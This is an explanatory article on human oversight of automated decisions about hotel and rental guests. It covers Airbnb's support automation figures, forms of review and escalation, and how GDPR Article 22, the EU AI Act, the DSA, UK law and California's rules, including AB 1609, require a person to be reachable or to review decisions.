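# Human oversight of automated decisions about hotel guests: when a person must be able to step in and how escalation is designed

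## Guest-facing automation and the ways a person can oversee it

Guest-facing automation is software that produces an outcome for a hotel guest or prospective guest without a staff member working it out. Hotels, booking platforms and short-term rental companies use it to answer questions, set room prices, refuse bookings, check identities, assign rooms and apply charges. Each of these outcomes is a guest-facing decision. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person approve, stop or reverse such a decision.

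Hotels have used revenue management systems for decades to forecast demand and recommend or publish room prices. Conversational software that can carry out requests as well as answer questions is newer. Airbnb, a marketplace where hosts rent out homes and a growing number of hotels sell rooms, told investors that its support assistant lets users cancel a reservation or change its dates inside the chat, according to CXM's *Airbnb’s AI Speeds Customer Service, Boosts Profits, Plans for Real World Impact*.

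### One guest, from search to the days after checkout

When a traveller searches a booking platform for two nights in Lisbon, software ranks the available places using her dates, her party size and the listings' records before she sees a price. Airbnb's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes rankings that favour higher-quality homes suited to the trip, and models that write highlights from hosts' descriptions and guests' reviews, including whether a home is family friendly. Rankings and summaries should count as decisions even though nobody is refused, because a parent who relies on a mistaken summary can book the wrong flat.

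A revenue management system calculates a price for each room type and night from the bookings so far, the rooms left, past demand and competitors' rates. On a rental platform the host sets the price, sometimes with the platform's own software. In November 2026, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said adoption of its dynamic pricing tool was strong but gave no figures, according to MarketBeat's *Airbnb Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), a machine-written summary of the call. Airbnb's checkout also selects promotions and credits for each guest, so two people booking the same flat for the same nights may pay different amounts.

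When a guest tries to book, screening software checks what the platform holds about the guest's account, payment and trip, then accepts, refuses or flags the booking. Airbnb uses AI to flag risky bookings, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026). Flagging leaves much more room for oversight than refusal, because a flagged booking can wait for a person to review it, while a refused guest has probably gone elsewhere.

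An identity check may come next. The system compares a photograph of the guest's passport with a picture of her face, then returns a match, a mismatch or a request for a better photograph. Willing (2026), in *AI Agents Handle 30% of Airbnb Customer Support Tickets*, quotes Chesky as saying that Airbnb has 200 million verified identities. At that volume, a check that wrongly failed one honest person in a thousand (an invented rate, for illustration) would shut out about 200,000 people.

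A guest might write a week before a trip to ask whether she can arrive at two in the morning. An automated assistant uses her message, her reservation, the listing's details and the company's policies to produce an answer, sometimes along with an action. Airbnb's assistant works in more than 50 languages, and in August 2026 the company planned to begin introducing a voice version for phone calls before the end of the year.

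Hotel software may assign a guest's room based on the room type, her arrival time, which rooms have been cleaned and her past preferences. *AI in luxury hospitality* (Harkison, 2026) presents this as one of the most welcome uses of automation, with the guest arriving to find her preferred room selected and the lighting adjusted. When the hotel is oversold, the same allocation process can leave a guest without a room.

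If the heating fails and a guest asks for a refund, an automated system can use the cancellation policy, the price she paid, her account of the problem and any photographs to set the amount, which may be zero. Airbnb wants to automate more of this. The AI travel agent it plans to launch in the first half of 2027 should help guests with refunds, rebooking, payment problems and round-the-clock safety support, according to the shareholder letter quoted in Perez's *Airbnb says it's launching an AI travel agent*.

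Two automated decisions can still affect a guest after she has gone home. One is a charge to her card for damage or smoking, based on a sensor reading, a cleaner's photographs or a host's claim. The other is an account ban, based on her record of disputed payments, complaints and failed checks, which blocks every later attempt to book.

One automated decision about a guest can affect later ones. Suppose a faulty smoke sensor triggers a €250 charge and the guest disputes it with her bank. The dispute is recorded as a payment risk, and a year later the software that screens bookings refuses her. A reviewer who looks only at the refusal will find that the software applied its rule correctly, because the error occurred three steps earlier, in the sensor.

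### Three forms of oversight

Under *human-in-the-loop* oversight, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. A hotel's software might draft the €250 smoking charge from the sensor log, and the duty manager would check the log and the housekeeper's photographs before the hotel charges the guest. If she catches an error, the guest never learns of it. This review delays decisions and takes staff time. At four minutes a case, 60 cases a day take four hours.

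*Human-on-the-loop* oversight means that the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or take over. For example, a revenue manager might follow the night's prices on a dashboard, with the power to freeze them. Guests get an immediate outcome, but errors also reach them until the manager intervenes, so how well this oversight works depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. If the system publishes a rate of €19 instead of €190 at 2 a.m., four guests book each hour, and the manager notices at 7 a.m., then 20 people hold confirmations at a tenth of the intended price.

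With *after-the-fact review*, a person examines a decision that has already taken effect, either on appeal or as part of a sample, and can reverse it. In an appeal, a guest whom the software has denied a refund writes to the hotel, and the guest relations manager reads the file and pays her. To sample decisions, the manager might read one chat in twenty every Friday. Appeals help only the guests who complain. Sampling shows how often the software makes mistakes, but at that rate it misses, on average, nineteen out of twenty wronged guests. Reversing a decision also doesn't always restore what the guest lost. Someone left without a room at midnight can get her money back later, but the hotel can no longer give her a room for that night.

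People often use "human in the loop" for any arrangement that involves staff. The narrower definition is more useful because the three forms of oversight differ in when the person acts and what she can still prevent. A receptionist who hands over the key to a room that software chose is outside the loop unless the assignment waits for her approval.

A hotel can also use more than one form of oversight for the same kind of decision. Its software might pay refunds of up to €50 by itself, with a person reviewing a weekly sample, and hold anything larger for a manager to approve. The €50 is the software's authority limit, the largest commitment it may make without approval.

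### Escalation, handover and override

Three further terms describe what happens when a case moves from software to staff. For example, a guest writes at 23:40 that her door will not lock, and the chatbot replies with a reset instruction and an offer of a €20 voucher. *Escalation* is the passing of the case from the software to a person, and the condition that starts it is the trigger (here perhaps the word "lock" in a message from a guest already in the building). The guest can also start an escalation by asking for a person, as can a supervisor watching the conversation. The *handover* is the transfer itself, in which the night manager receives the case, the conversation so far and the responsibility for finishing it. If the manager then moves the guest to another room instead of giving her the voucher, that is an *override*, which means that a person replaces the software's output with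 a different one.

Escalation, handover and override don't always occur together. A case can escalate to a queue that nobody reads until morning, so a guest who was promised a person has to wait until then. After a smooth handover, the manager may simply confirm what the software already offered, sometimes rightly. A revenue manager can also override a published price without any escalation, for example because she knows about a concert that the forecast left out.

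Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky told analysts that the company started with customer service because he considered it the hardest problem in AI, with high stakes and no room for invented answers. Customer Experience Dive reported that he listed passing a call to a live agent at the right time as one of the difficulties.

### How much Airbnb settles without staff

Airbnb has repeatedly published figures on how much of its customer support runs without a human agent. These figures show the current scale of automation fairly well, as long as the reader checks what each percentage is based on.

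Airbnb's assistant went live in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that by August, Chesky was telling analysts it had reduced the need for human intervention by 15%. That figure measures a fall from an earlier level, so it isn't comparable with the later ones, which are shares of issues resolved. In February 2026 the company put the share at about a third in North America, and TechCentral.ie's *Airbnb* (2026) adds that this covered only requests in written chat. Airbnb's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) then gave a figure for guests who contact support through the assistant, and the second-quarter letter gave one for issues "that begin with our AI assistant". The basis changed again in November, when The Straits Times' *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026), a Reuters report, gave a share of all issues. The Raymond James analysts cited in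 Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) also give a share of all issues.

| Period | Share resolved without a human agent | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported February 2026 | About a third | Support tickets in North America, written chat only | Willing; TechCentral.ie |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over 40% | Issues of guests who contact support through the assistant | Airbnb |
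| Second quarter of 2026 | Nearly 45% | Issues that begin with the assistant | Airbnb |
| Second quarter of 2026, as given in November | One third | All issues | The Straits Times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 40% | All issues | The Straits Times |

Automation rose over the summer from a third to 40% of all issues, although the table seems to show a fall from 45% to 40% if the third column is ignored. In February, Airbnb had expected AI to handle more than 30% of tickets worldwide within a year, so by its own count it reached that level early.

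The two figures for the second quarter can be used to estimate roughly how many issues began with the assistant. Of every 1,000 issues Airbnb received, one third, or about 333, ended without a human agent. If all 333 began with the assistant, and they make up 45% of the issues that began there, then about 740 issues began with the assistant. This is an upper limit, because the number is lower if Airbnb also counts issues that guests solved on a help page. The other 667 issues either went to a person or stayed unresolved. On this estimate, about 407 of them began with the assistant and 260 did not.

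Press reports tend to leave out which inquiries a percentage covers. *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky says AI writes 60% of its code* (Glodek, 2026) gives the August figure as 45% of "user inquiries", and PYMNTS also refers to customer inquiries in general. The share for all issues that quarter was a third, so a hotel manager who uses 45% as a benchmark for her whole support desk sets her target about twelve percentage points too high.

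Airbnb itself counts the issues its assistant resolves, and it reports the result to investors alongside the savings. Support cost per booking fell by about 16% year over year in the second quarter and by more than 17% in the third. The second-quarter letter does not define "resolved". A guest who gives up may look much like a guest who got help, which is the known weakness of the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a person taking part. *How AI has transformed customer service at Airbnb* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Airbnb's finance chief, Ellie Mertz, credits the assistant with fewer contacts that need an agent and better satisfaction scores. The second-quarter letter also cites a benchmark by an unnamed consulting firm, which rated the assistant best among those of six travel platforms in the United States. None of this is reason to think the figures are false, and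 it would be odd for a company to misstate such a number to shareholders, but a truthful count of "resolved" issues can still include guests who would say their issue was not resolved.

The series also covers only the part of the Lisbon traveller's journey where she asks for help. It doesn't show how many bookings the risk screen stopped, or how many of those a person looked at.

Even so, about six in ten issues in the November count still reach a person or go unresolved. Anyone responsible for such a system therefore has to ask when a person must be available and whether that person's presence changes the outcome. Some laws settle part of the first question by giving guests a right to reach a person. On the second, an agent who reads the refund policy back to the guest from the same screen, with no authority to pay her, does not change the outcome.

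## Decisions about a guest that the law says a person must be able to review

The broadest of these laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It applies to any hotel or platform established in the EU, and to any company elsewhere that offers rooms to people in the EU. Article 22 covers decisions about a guest that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on her. Such a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, and even then the guest usually has the right to have a person review it.

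The EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, even though the text describes a "right not to be subject" to such decisions. A hotel can therefore breach it even if no guest objects.

### Whether there is a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked what the information was based on, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weightings secret and said its clients made the decisions.

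The CJEU held that producing the score was already a decision, because the banks drew strongly on it and refused almost all customers with a low score. The court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The customer would then have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which generally could not give one, and not from SCHUFA, which could.

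Hotels that buy fraud scores from an outside vendor are in a similar position to the banks. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the outcome rested on a factual finding about how lenders used the score, so a hotel's own booking records matter. The Court did not set a percentage, but if the vendor flags 400 bookings in a year and the hotel refuses 392 of them, the score determines the outcome in 98% of those cases, and the vendor probably has duties under Article 22 alongside the hotel. If staff investigate the 400 and accept 150, the score is more plausibly one piece of evidence among several.

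A hotel in this position should also make sure its contract requires the vendor to explain individual scores. Otherwise the front desk will be unable to explain a guest's score, just as the bank would have been unable to explain OQ's.

### Whether software alone took it

Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. The staff member needs the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions similarly require a reviewer who can change the result and who considers all the relevant data.

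The best-known test of human review involved four Uber drivers who challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud, as netzpolitik.org recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not established what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had heard the drivers' side first.

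In two related cases, the same court ordered Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to give drivers meaningful information about certain automated systems, including Ola's score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. These rulings come from one national court and concern people's livelihoods, so they don't bind a Spanish or German judge deciding a hotel guest's case. They are still the closest guide to what a court will want to see, because the process was so similar to the one for hotel guests. Software flags fraud, a remote team confirms it, and the account closes.

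A company that relies on human review therefore has to be able to prove that the review happened. Suppose one employee confirms 240 refused bookings in a two-hour shift. She has 30 seconds for each, which is barely enough to open the payment history and too little to consider an explanation from the guest. A log showing that she agreed with the software every time wouldn't prove that she failed to think about the bookings, but it would make it harder for the company to show that she did. Useful evidence would include what information she could see, how long she spent on each booking, what training she had and how often she disagreed with the software.

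Whether a refusal is solely automated also depends on the form of oversight. If a person carries out a real review before the refusal takes effect (human-in-the-loop), the decision is no longer solely automated. A manager who watches a dashboard of refusals (human-on-the-loop) has probably not taken part in any particular one that she let pass. If a person reviews the refusal only after the fact, the original decision remains solely automated and still needs an exception.

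### Whether the effect is serious enough

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling her contract or denying a refund that the contract gives her. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The 2018 guidelines list as factors how far the decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against her.

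Most automated decisions about a stay fall well short of the threshold in Article 22. Assigning a guest room 214 instead of 316 does not significantly affect her, unless she uses a wheelchair and can only enter the bathroom in 316. Because the same output can fall inside or outside Article 22 depending on the guest, it is difficult to classify decisions by type in advance.

### Exceptions and safeguards

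Article 22 allows a solely automated decision with serious effects if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Hotels and platforms will mostly want to rely on the contract, but they will have difficulty showing that the automated decision is "necessary". Suppose a platform takes 100,000 bookings a day. Reviewing each for four minutes would take about 6,700 hours, or more than 800 eight-hour shifts, so automated screening looks necessary. But if the software flags 1% of bookings, staff could review those 1,000 cases in about 67 hours, or nine shifts. High volume supports letting software accept bookings and flag doubtful ones, but it is a much weaker reason to let software issue the final refusal.

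A hotel can't easily get around this by asking for consent. Ticking "I agree to the terms" is not explicit consent to an automated refusal, and consent is hardly free if the guest can't book without giving it. A law can authorise automated decisions for fraud monitoring, an example given in recital 71 of the GDPR, but the hotel would have to point to the particular law.

The law further restricts solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify a person. A system that compares a guest's face with her passport photograph to identify her uses such data. A solely automated decision based on it requires either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases. A hotel that relies on consent must offer another way to check in, such as showing the passport at the desk.

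Where the contract or consent exception applies, the guest has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR doesn't require a person to review the decision before it takes effect, so review afterwards can satisfy it. The company must respond to a request without undue delay and normally within a month, which is too slow for a guest who is locked out of a flat at midnight.

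The hotel must also tell guests in advance that it takes such decisions, and give meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. The Court of Justice considered what this means for an individual case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula or an account of every computing step would not be enough.

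The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. A refused guest could be told, "The system counted your account as new because you opened it two days ago. After 30 days it would have accepted this booking." She could act on that, for instance by proving she has an older account under her maiden name. A platform may worry that fraudsters would use this information too. Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

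### Four cases from hotels and platforms

*A chatbot gives a wrong answer.* A chatbot tells a guest that the hotel has parking, and she arrives to find none. Article 22 almost certainly doesn't apply, because the chatbot gave her false information but didn't make a decision about her. Contract or consumer law may still hold the hotel to the answer, but neither gives her a right to have a person review it beforehand.

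It is different if she asks for her €300 back because the heating failed and the chatbot refuses. The software has decided what she gets under her contract, and if the refusal is the hotel's final position, there is a good argument that it has a legal effect. However, recital 71 describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, and a rule about cancellation dates doesn't evaluate the guest. But the operative text of Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that profiling isn't essential, and the Court read "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA*. Neither *SCHUFA* nor *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* settles whether Article 22 covers a hotel refund. A hotel can avoid the question by having the chatbot pass disputed refunds to someone with authority to pay them.

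*A fraud score stops a booking.* The software evaluates the guest, and the refusal closely resembles an automatic refusal of credit. The doubt is whether the effect on the guest is significant enough for the law to apply. The Lisbon traveller loses little if she can quickly book a similar room nearby for the same price, but she may lose the trip if there is a big concert that night and nothing else is free. The effect is also larger when many hotels use the same vendor, because one bad score can lead to refusals on several sites, and no individual hotel will see that this has happened. A company can't usually know which of these situations a guest is in, so it is safer to treat final refusals as covered and have someone review them.

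*A platform bans a guest everywhere.* This is the strongest of the four cases for applying Article 22. A ban lasts, ends a contract, and excludes the guest from thousands of properties whose owners never objected to her. It resembles Uber's deactivation of drivers, although a driver loses her income and a guest usually loses only convenience. The loss is more serious for a nurse who works three-month placements and finds her housing on the platform, so it would be hard to argue that a permanent ban never significantly affects anyone.

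*A personalised price is so high that it shuts someone out.* The 2018 guidelines accept that personalised pricing could have a significant effect if prohibitively high prices effectively bar someone from a service. If most guests see €190 and one sees €900 because the software has inferred from her account that she is likely to cause damage, she has in practice been refused, whereas a guest who sees €198 has not. The law starts to apply somewhere between those figures, but the guidelines don't say where. A revenue management system that charges everyone €260 instead of €190 because the city is full has not made a decision based on the individual guest's data. Separately, EU consumer law requires a seller to tell consumers when it has personalised a price by automated means, even if the difference is small, but this duty doesn't give the guest a right to have anyone review the price.

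### Whether Article 22 is about to change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rule as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The argument above about nine reviewers would then no longer hold. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, made a similar criticism.

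EU member states, which negotiate in the Council, seem to have resisted. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) later announced that the member states had settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Summaries in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* list changes on pseudonymised data, research and biometric verification, among others, but don't mention Article 22. This suggests that the final position also leaves out the structural changes, but it is not conclusive, because a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European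 Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would have amended fourteen articles of the GDPR, more than a news summary is likely to name.

On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before talks could begin. noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments by members of the Parliament on data protection and online privacy. In late 2026, then, Article 22 still applies exactly as it did when the Court decided SCHUFA, and a hotel that drops its human review in anticipation of the Omnibus would be breaking the law.

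### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by risk. Its human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and two of its articles divide those duties between the company that develops a system and the company that uses it.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires a hotel that operates a high-risk system to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hotel must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes decisions about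 them or helps to make them.

Few hotel systems have to meet these duties, because the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) covers only specific uses in areas such as employment, education, border control and essential services. It doesn't mention customer service, room prices or accommodation. The entry for creditworthiness leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, so it doesn't cover a system that checks bookings for stolen cards. A separate transparency duty requires a chatbot to make clear to guests that they are dealing with a machine, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise the chatbot's answers.

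A hotel's biometric systems could fall under Annex III. The annex excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who she claims to be, such as one that matches a guest's face with her own passport. It does cover remote biometric identification, such as a lobby camera that compares everyone who walks in with a list of banned guests. Under Article 14, the hotel may not act on a match from that camera until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A hotel with one receptionist on duty at night can't meet that rule unless it can call on a second person elsewhere.

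Emotion recognition is also on the Act's high-risk list, and hotels might adopt it without noticing. The Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A phone assistant that infers from a caller's voice that she is angry, and so passes her to a manager, is using emotion recognition. Escalating a written chat because it contains the words "this is outrageous" doesn't count, because text is not biometric data. According to the Act's recitals, detecting a raised voice doesn't count either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, so a hotel can't otherwise use it to assess the mood of its own call-centre staff.

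None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The AI part of the Omnibus, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law, is already in force. It postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les* reported in November. The earlier date applies to biometrics and the later one to AI in regulated products. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* gives lifts and toys as examples of these products, so the later date would affect a hotel group mainly through its building equipment. The GDPR already applies to the lobby camera, and its rules on biometric data may well prohibit the camera long before the AI Act requires two reviewers.

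### Bans and the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires online platforms to give users at least six months to complain about certain decisions, including account suspensions. The original suspension can be fully automatic, but Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not by automated means alone.

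Article 20 may not help every banned guest, because it applies only when the platform acts because *information provided by the user* is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. It clearly covers a guest who loses her account over an abusive review or a profile with a false name. It is less clear that it covers a guest who is banned because a host reported a party or a model predicted that she would hold one, since neither ban is obviously based on information she provided.

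A guest could argue that the DSA covers her ban because her profile, messages and booking details are information that the platform judged incompatible with its terms. The platform would reply that the DSA regulates content moderation, and that broken furniture isn't content. The question is unsettled. The platform's reading seems closer to the wording, though the guest's has some force when a ban rests on what she typed into a booking form. Platforms that already have reviewers for content complaints could send all guest bans to them with little added complexity, and Article 22 of the GDPR probably requires a way to have a person review many of those bans anyway.

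The DSA is fully in force and applies to booking platforms and rental marketplaces. It doesn't help someone whom a hotel bars from its own website, because a hotel selling its own rooms isn't an online platform under the Act. Article 20 also exempts micro and small enterprises.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The new text defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, a company must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

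The larger change is the end of the general prohibition. When software refuses a booking, a British hotel can now rely on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, including its legitimate interests, and doesn't have to show that the refusal was necessary for a contract. The one exception is a new category of "recognised" legitimate interests, which it can't rely on. If the decision is significant, Article 22C still requires the hotel to tell the guest about it and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, so automated face checks remain restricted. Article 22D lets the government define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect.

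A guest refused by a London hotel therefore has nearly the same right to a person as one refused in Lisbon. The rules differ on whether the hotel may use software to refuse the guest. A London hotel that markets rooms to people in the EU may have to follow both sets of rules for those guests, and the simplest way to do that is to apply the EU's.

### California and the rest of the United States

The United States has no federal law equivalent to Article 22. California comes closest, with regulations on automated decision-making technology under its consumer privacy law. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on its use.

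California's definition of human involvement is the most practical one discussed here. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology has substantially replaced human judgment and the rules apply. A hotel group that wants one test for its reviewers in every country could reasonably start with these requirements and add that reviewers must have enough time to do the work.

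The rules cover only a "significant decision", one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The list does not include hotels or travel, and a two-night stay is a poor fit for "housing", so the rules probably don't cover an automated refusal of an ordinary booking or a high room price. A three-month let to someone with no other home looks much more like housing, so a platform that offers monthly stays may not be exempt. Payment by instalments counts as a financial service, so the rules could cover software's refusal to let a guest pay in four parts even if they don't cover its refusal of her booking.

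Where the rules apply, the business must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and let people opt out of the automated process. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

American guests may have other rights after a background check under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that covers more than credit. If a platform refuses a guest even partly because of a criminal record report it bought from a consumer reporting agency, it must notify her. The notice must name the agency, state that the agency didn't make the decision, and tell her that she can dispute any errors and has 60 days to request a free copy of the report. If she disputes something, the agency must investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete what it can't verify.

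Suppose a platform refuses a guest on 1 June because the report contains a conviction belonging to someone with the same name. She disputes it the next day, but the agency doesn't correct it until 28 June, after her trip on 10 June. The Act protects the accuracy of the report, but it doesn't oblige the platform to reconsider the refusal after the correction or to have a person look at it at any stage. If the platform relied only on its own records of her earlier stays, there is generally no consumer report, so these rights don't arise.

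### Decisions, laws and duties

The table gives the position in late 2026. "Review" means review by a person who can change the outcome.

| Decision | Law | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives wrong general information | None of the laws above requires review | Tell guests in the EU that they are dealing with a machine |
| Chatbot finally refuses a refund | GDPR Article 22, arguably | Have a person decide, or rely on an exception and offer review |
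| Fraud score stops a booking in the EU | GDPR Article 22, if the effect is significant | Same, and explain how the guest's data led to the result |
| Fraud score stops a booking in the UK | UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D, if the effect is significant | Inform the guest, hear her and offer review |
| Platform bans a guest | GDPR Article 22, probably | Have a person decide, or rely on an exception and offer review |
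| Platform bans a guest over a review or profile | DSA Article 20(6), as well as the GDPR | Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint |
| Personalised price shuts a guest out | GDPR Article 22, at an unsettled threshold | Offer review; disclose the personalisation at any price |
| Lobby camera identifies a banned guest | GDPR now; AI Act Articles 14 and 26 from December 2027 | Have a legal basis for biometric data; from 2027, two people must confirm each match |
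| Phone assistant infers anger from a guest's voice | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 from December 2027 | Assign a trained person with authority to oversee it |
| Software refuses instalments, or perhaps a long let, in California | Automated decision-making rules, from January 2027 for existing uses | Give notice and an explanation, with an opt-out or a human appeal |
| US platform refuses a guest over a background report | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Notify her of the agency and her right to dispute; no duty to review the refusal |

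## Laws that give a guest the right to reach a person

Article 22 almost certainly doesn't help the guest if a chatbot wrongly promised them parking. Some newer laws do, because they apply to any conversation with customer service, regardless of what the software decided. Under these laws, a guest asking whether the pool is heated has the same right to ask for a person as one disputing a €250 smoking charge.

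These laws are easier to apply than Article 22 because the company doesn't have to work out whether an effect was "similarly significant". It only has to recognise that a guest asked for a person and measure how long the guest waited. But an agent who answers in two minutes and has no authority over refunds can satisfy most of the rules below without changing anything for the guest.

California and Spain have the most detailed rules. Large hotel companies have to comply with Spain's by 28 December 2026 and California's by 1 January 2027.

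### California's AB 1609

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It sets no start date and isn't an urgency measure, so it takes effect on California's default date, 1 January 2027.

A covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every channel where it offers customer service. Typing "agent" into a chat is enough if the system understands it. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she is connected, it must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and her total wait to an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

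A company meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. If a hotel chain staffs its phones for a normal Saturday and misses the limit when a snowstorm closes an airport, it has probably not broken the law. The Act also excuses failures caused by emergencies, computer outages and unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's control.

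The Act protects people whose account address is in California, wherever the hotel is, so a guest from Chicago doesn't have the right while staying in Sacramento. It is less clear whether the Act covers someone who booked through a travel agent and has no account. A chain can avoid sorting guests by address by giving everyone the same access.

Customer service under the Act includes service to prospective customers, so a Californian whose booking the software refused can also ask for a person. The Act doesn't require that person to reconsider the refusal.

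Many branded hotels belong to separate companies that pay to use the name, and the Act has no rule for adding their revenue to the brand's. A brand with $3 billion in revenue would have to offer a person in its app and on its central phone line, but the owner of one 120-room franchise would probably not have to do so on the hotel's own phone, even though guests see the same name.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act, so a guest can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If every ignored request counts separately, the penalties for 1,000 of them could reach $9,995,000. If a broken "agent" button counts once, the maximum is $5,000, or 0.001% of revenue for a business at the threshold.

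### A California guest at two in the morning

Suppose a guest with a California address is staying in Denver, and her heating fails at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The hotel chain's chat assistant sends her instructions for resetting the thermostat. They don't work, so she types "agent" to ask for a person.

The company's duty applies only during its regular business hours, which the Act defines as the hours when it customarily maintains customer-service functions, giving ten hours a day, five days a week as an example. If the chain staffs its support from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, it doesn't have to connect her that night. She can ask again at 8 a.m. on Monday, and the chain can then offer her an appointment as late as Tuesday morning.

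If the chain runs its support centre around the clock, its regular hours plausibly include 2 a.m., and it has to try to connect her within 15 minutes or give her an appointment. The law requires more of a chain that already offers night support than of one that doesn't, and a chain could reduce its duties by ending night support.

The Act's definition of a customer service agent is broad enough to include a hotel's night receptionist, so a prosecutor could argue that a hotel with a staffed desk maintains customer service all night. The chain could reply that its support centre is open ten hours a day, and that the definition accepts these as regular hours. No court has ruled on the question because the law isn't yet in force. The practical answer is for the chat assistant to pass night-time requests to the front desk of the guest's hotel. That works under either interpretation, and the receptionist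 may be able to help in person.

The appointment option also weakens the right during the day. The chain could comply by giving a guest who can't get into her room at 4 p.m. on Monday an appointment for 3:30 p.m. on Tuesday.

### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill was much stricter at first. In January, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author, announced that companies would have to provide a live representative by chat or phone within five minutes. By 14 April, companies would only have to make a good-faith effort to do so within 15 minutes, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), a summary for members before their vote. The appointment option came later. The table compares the first detailed version, as summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), with the law as signed.

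| | First detailed version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | Five minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Standard | A fixed limit | A good-faith effort |
| Telephone support | Compulsory for certain companies | No duty to add it if customers can promptly reach a person another way |
| Complaints about failing to reach anyone | Company must have a process | No such duty |
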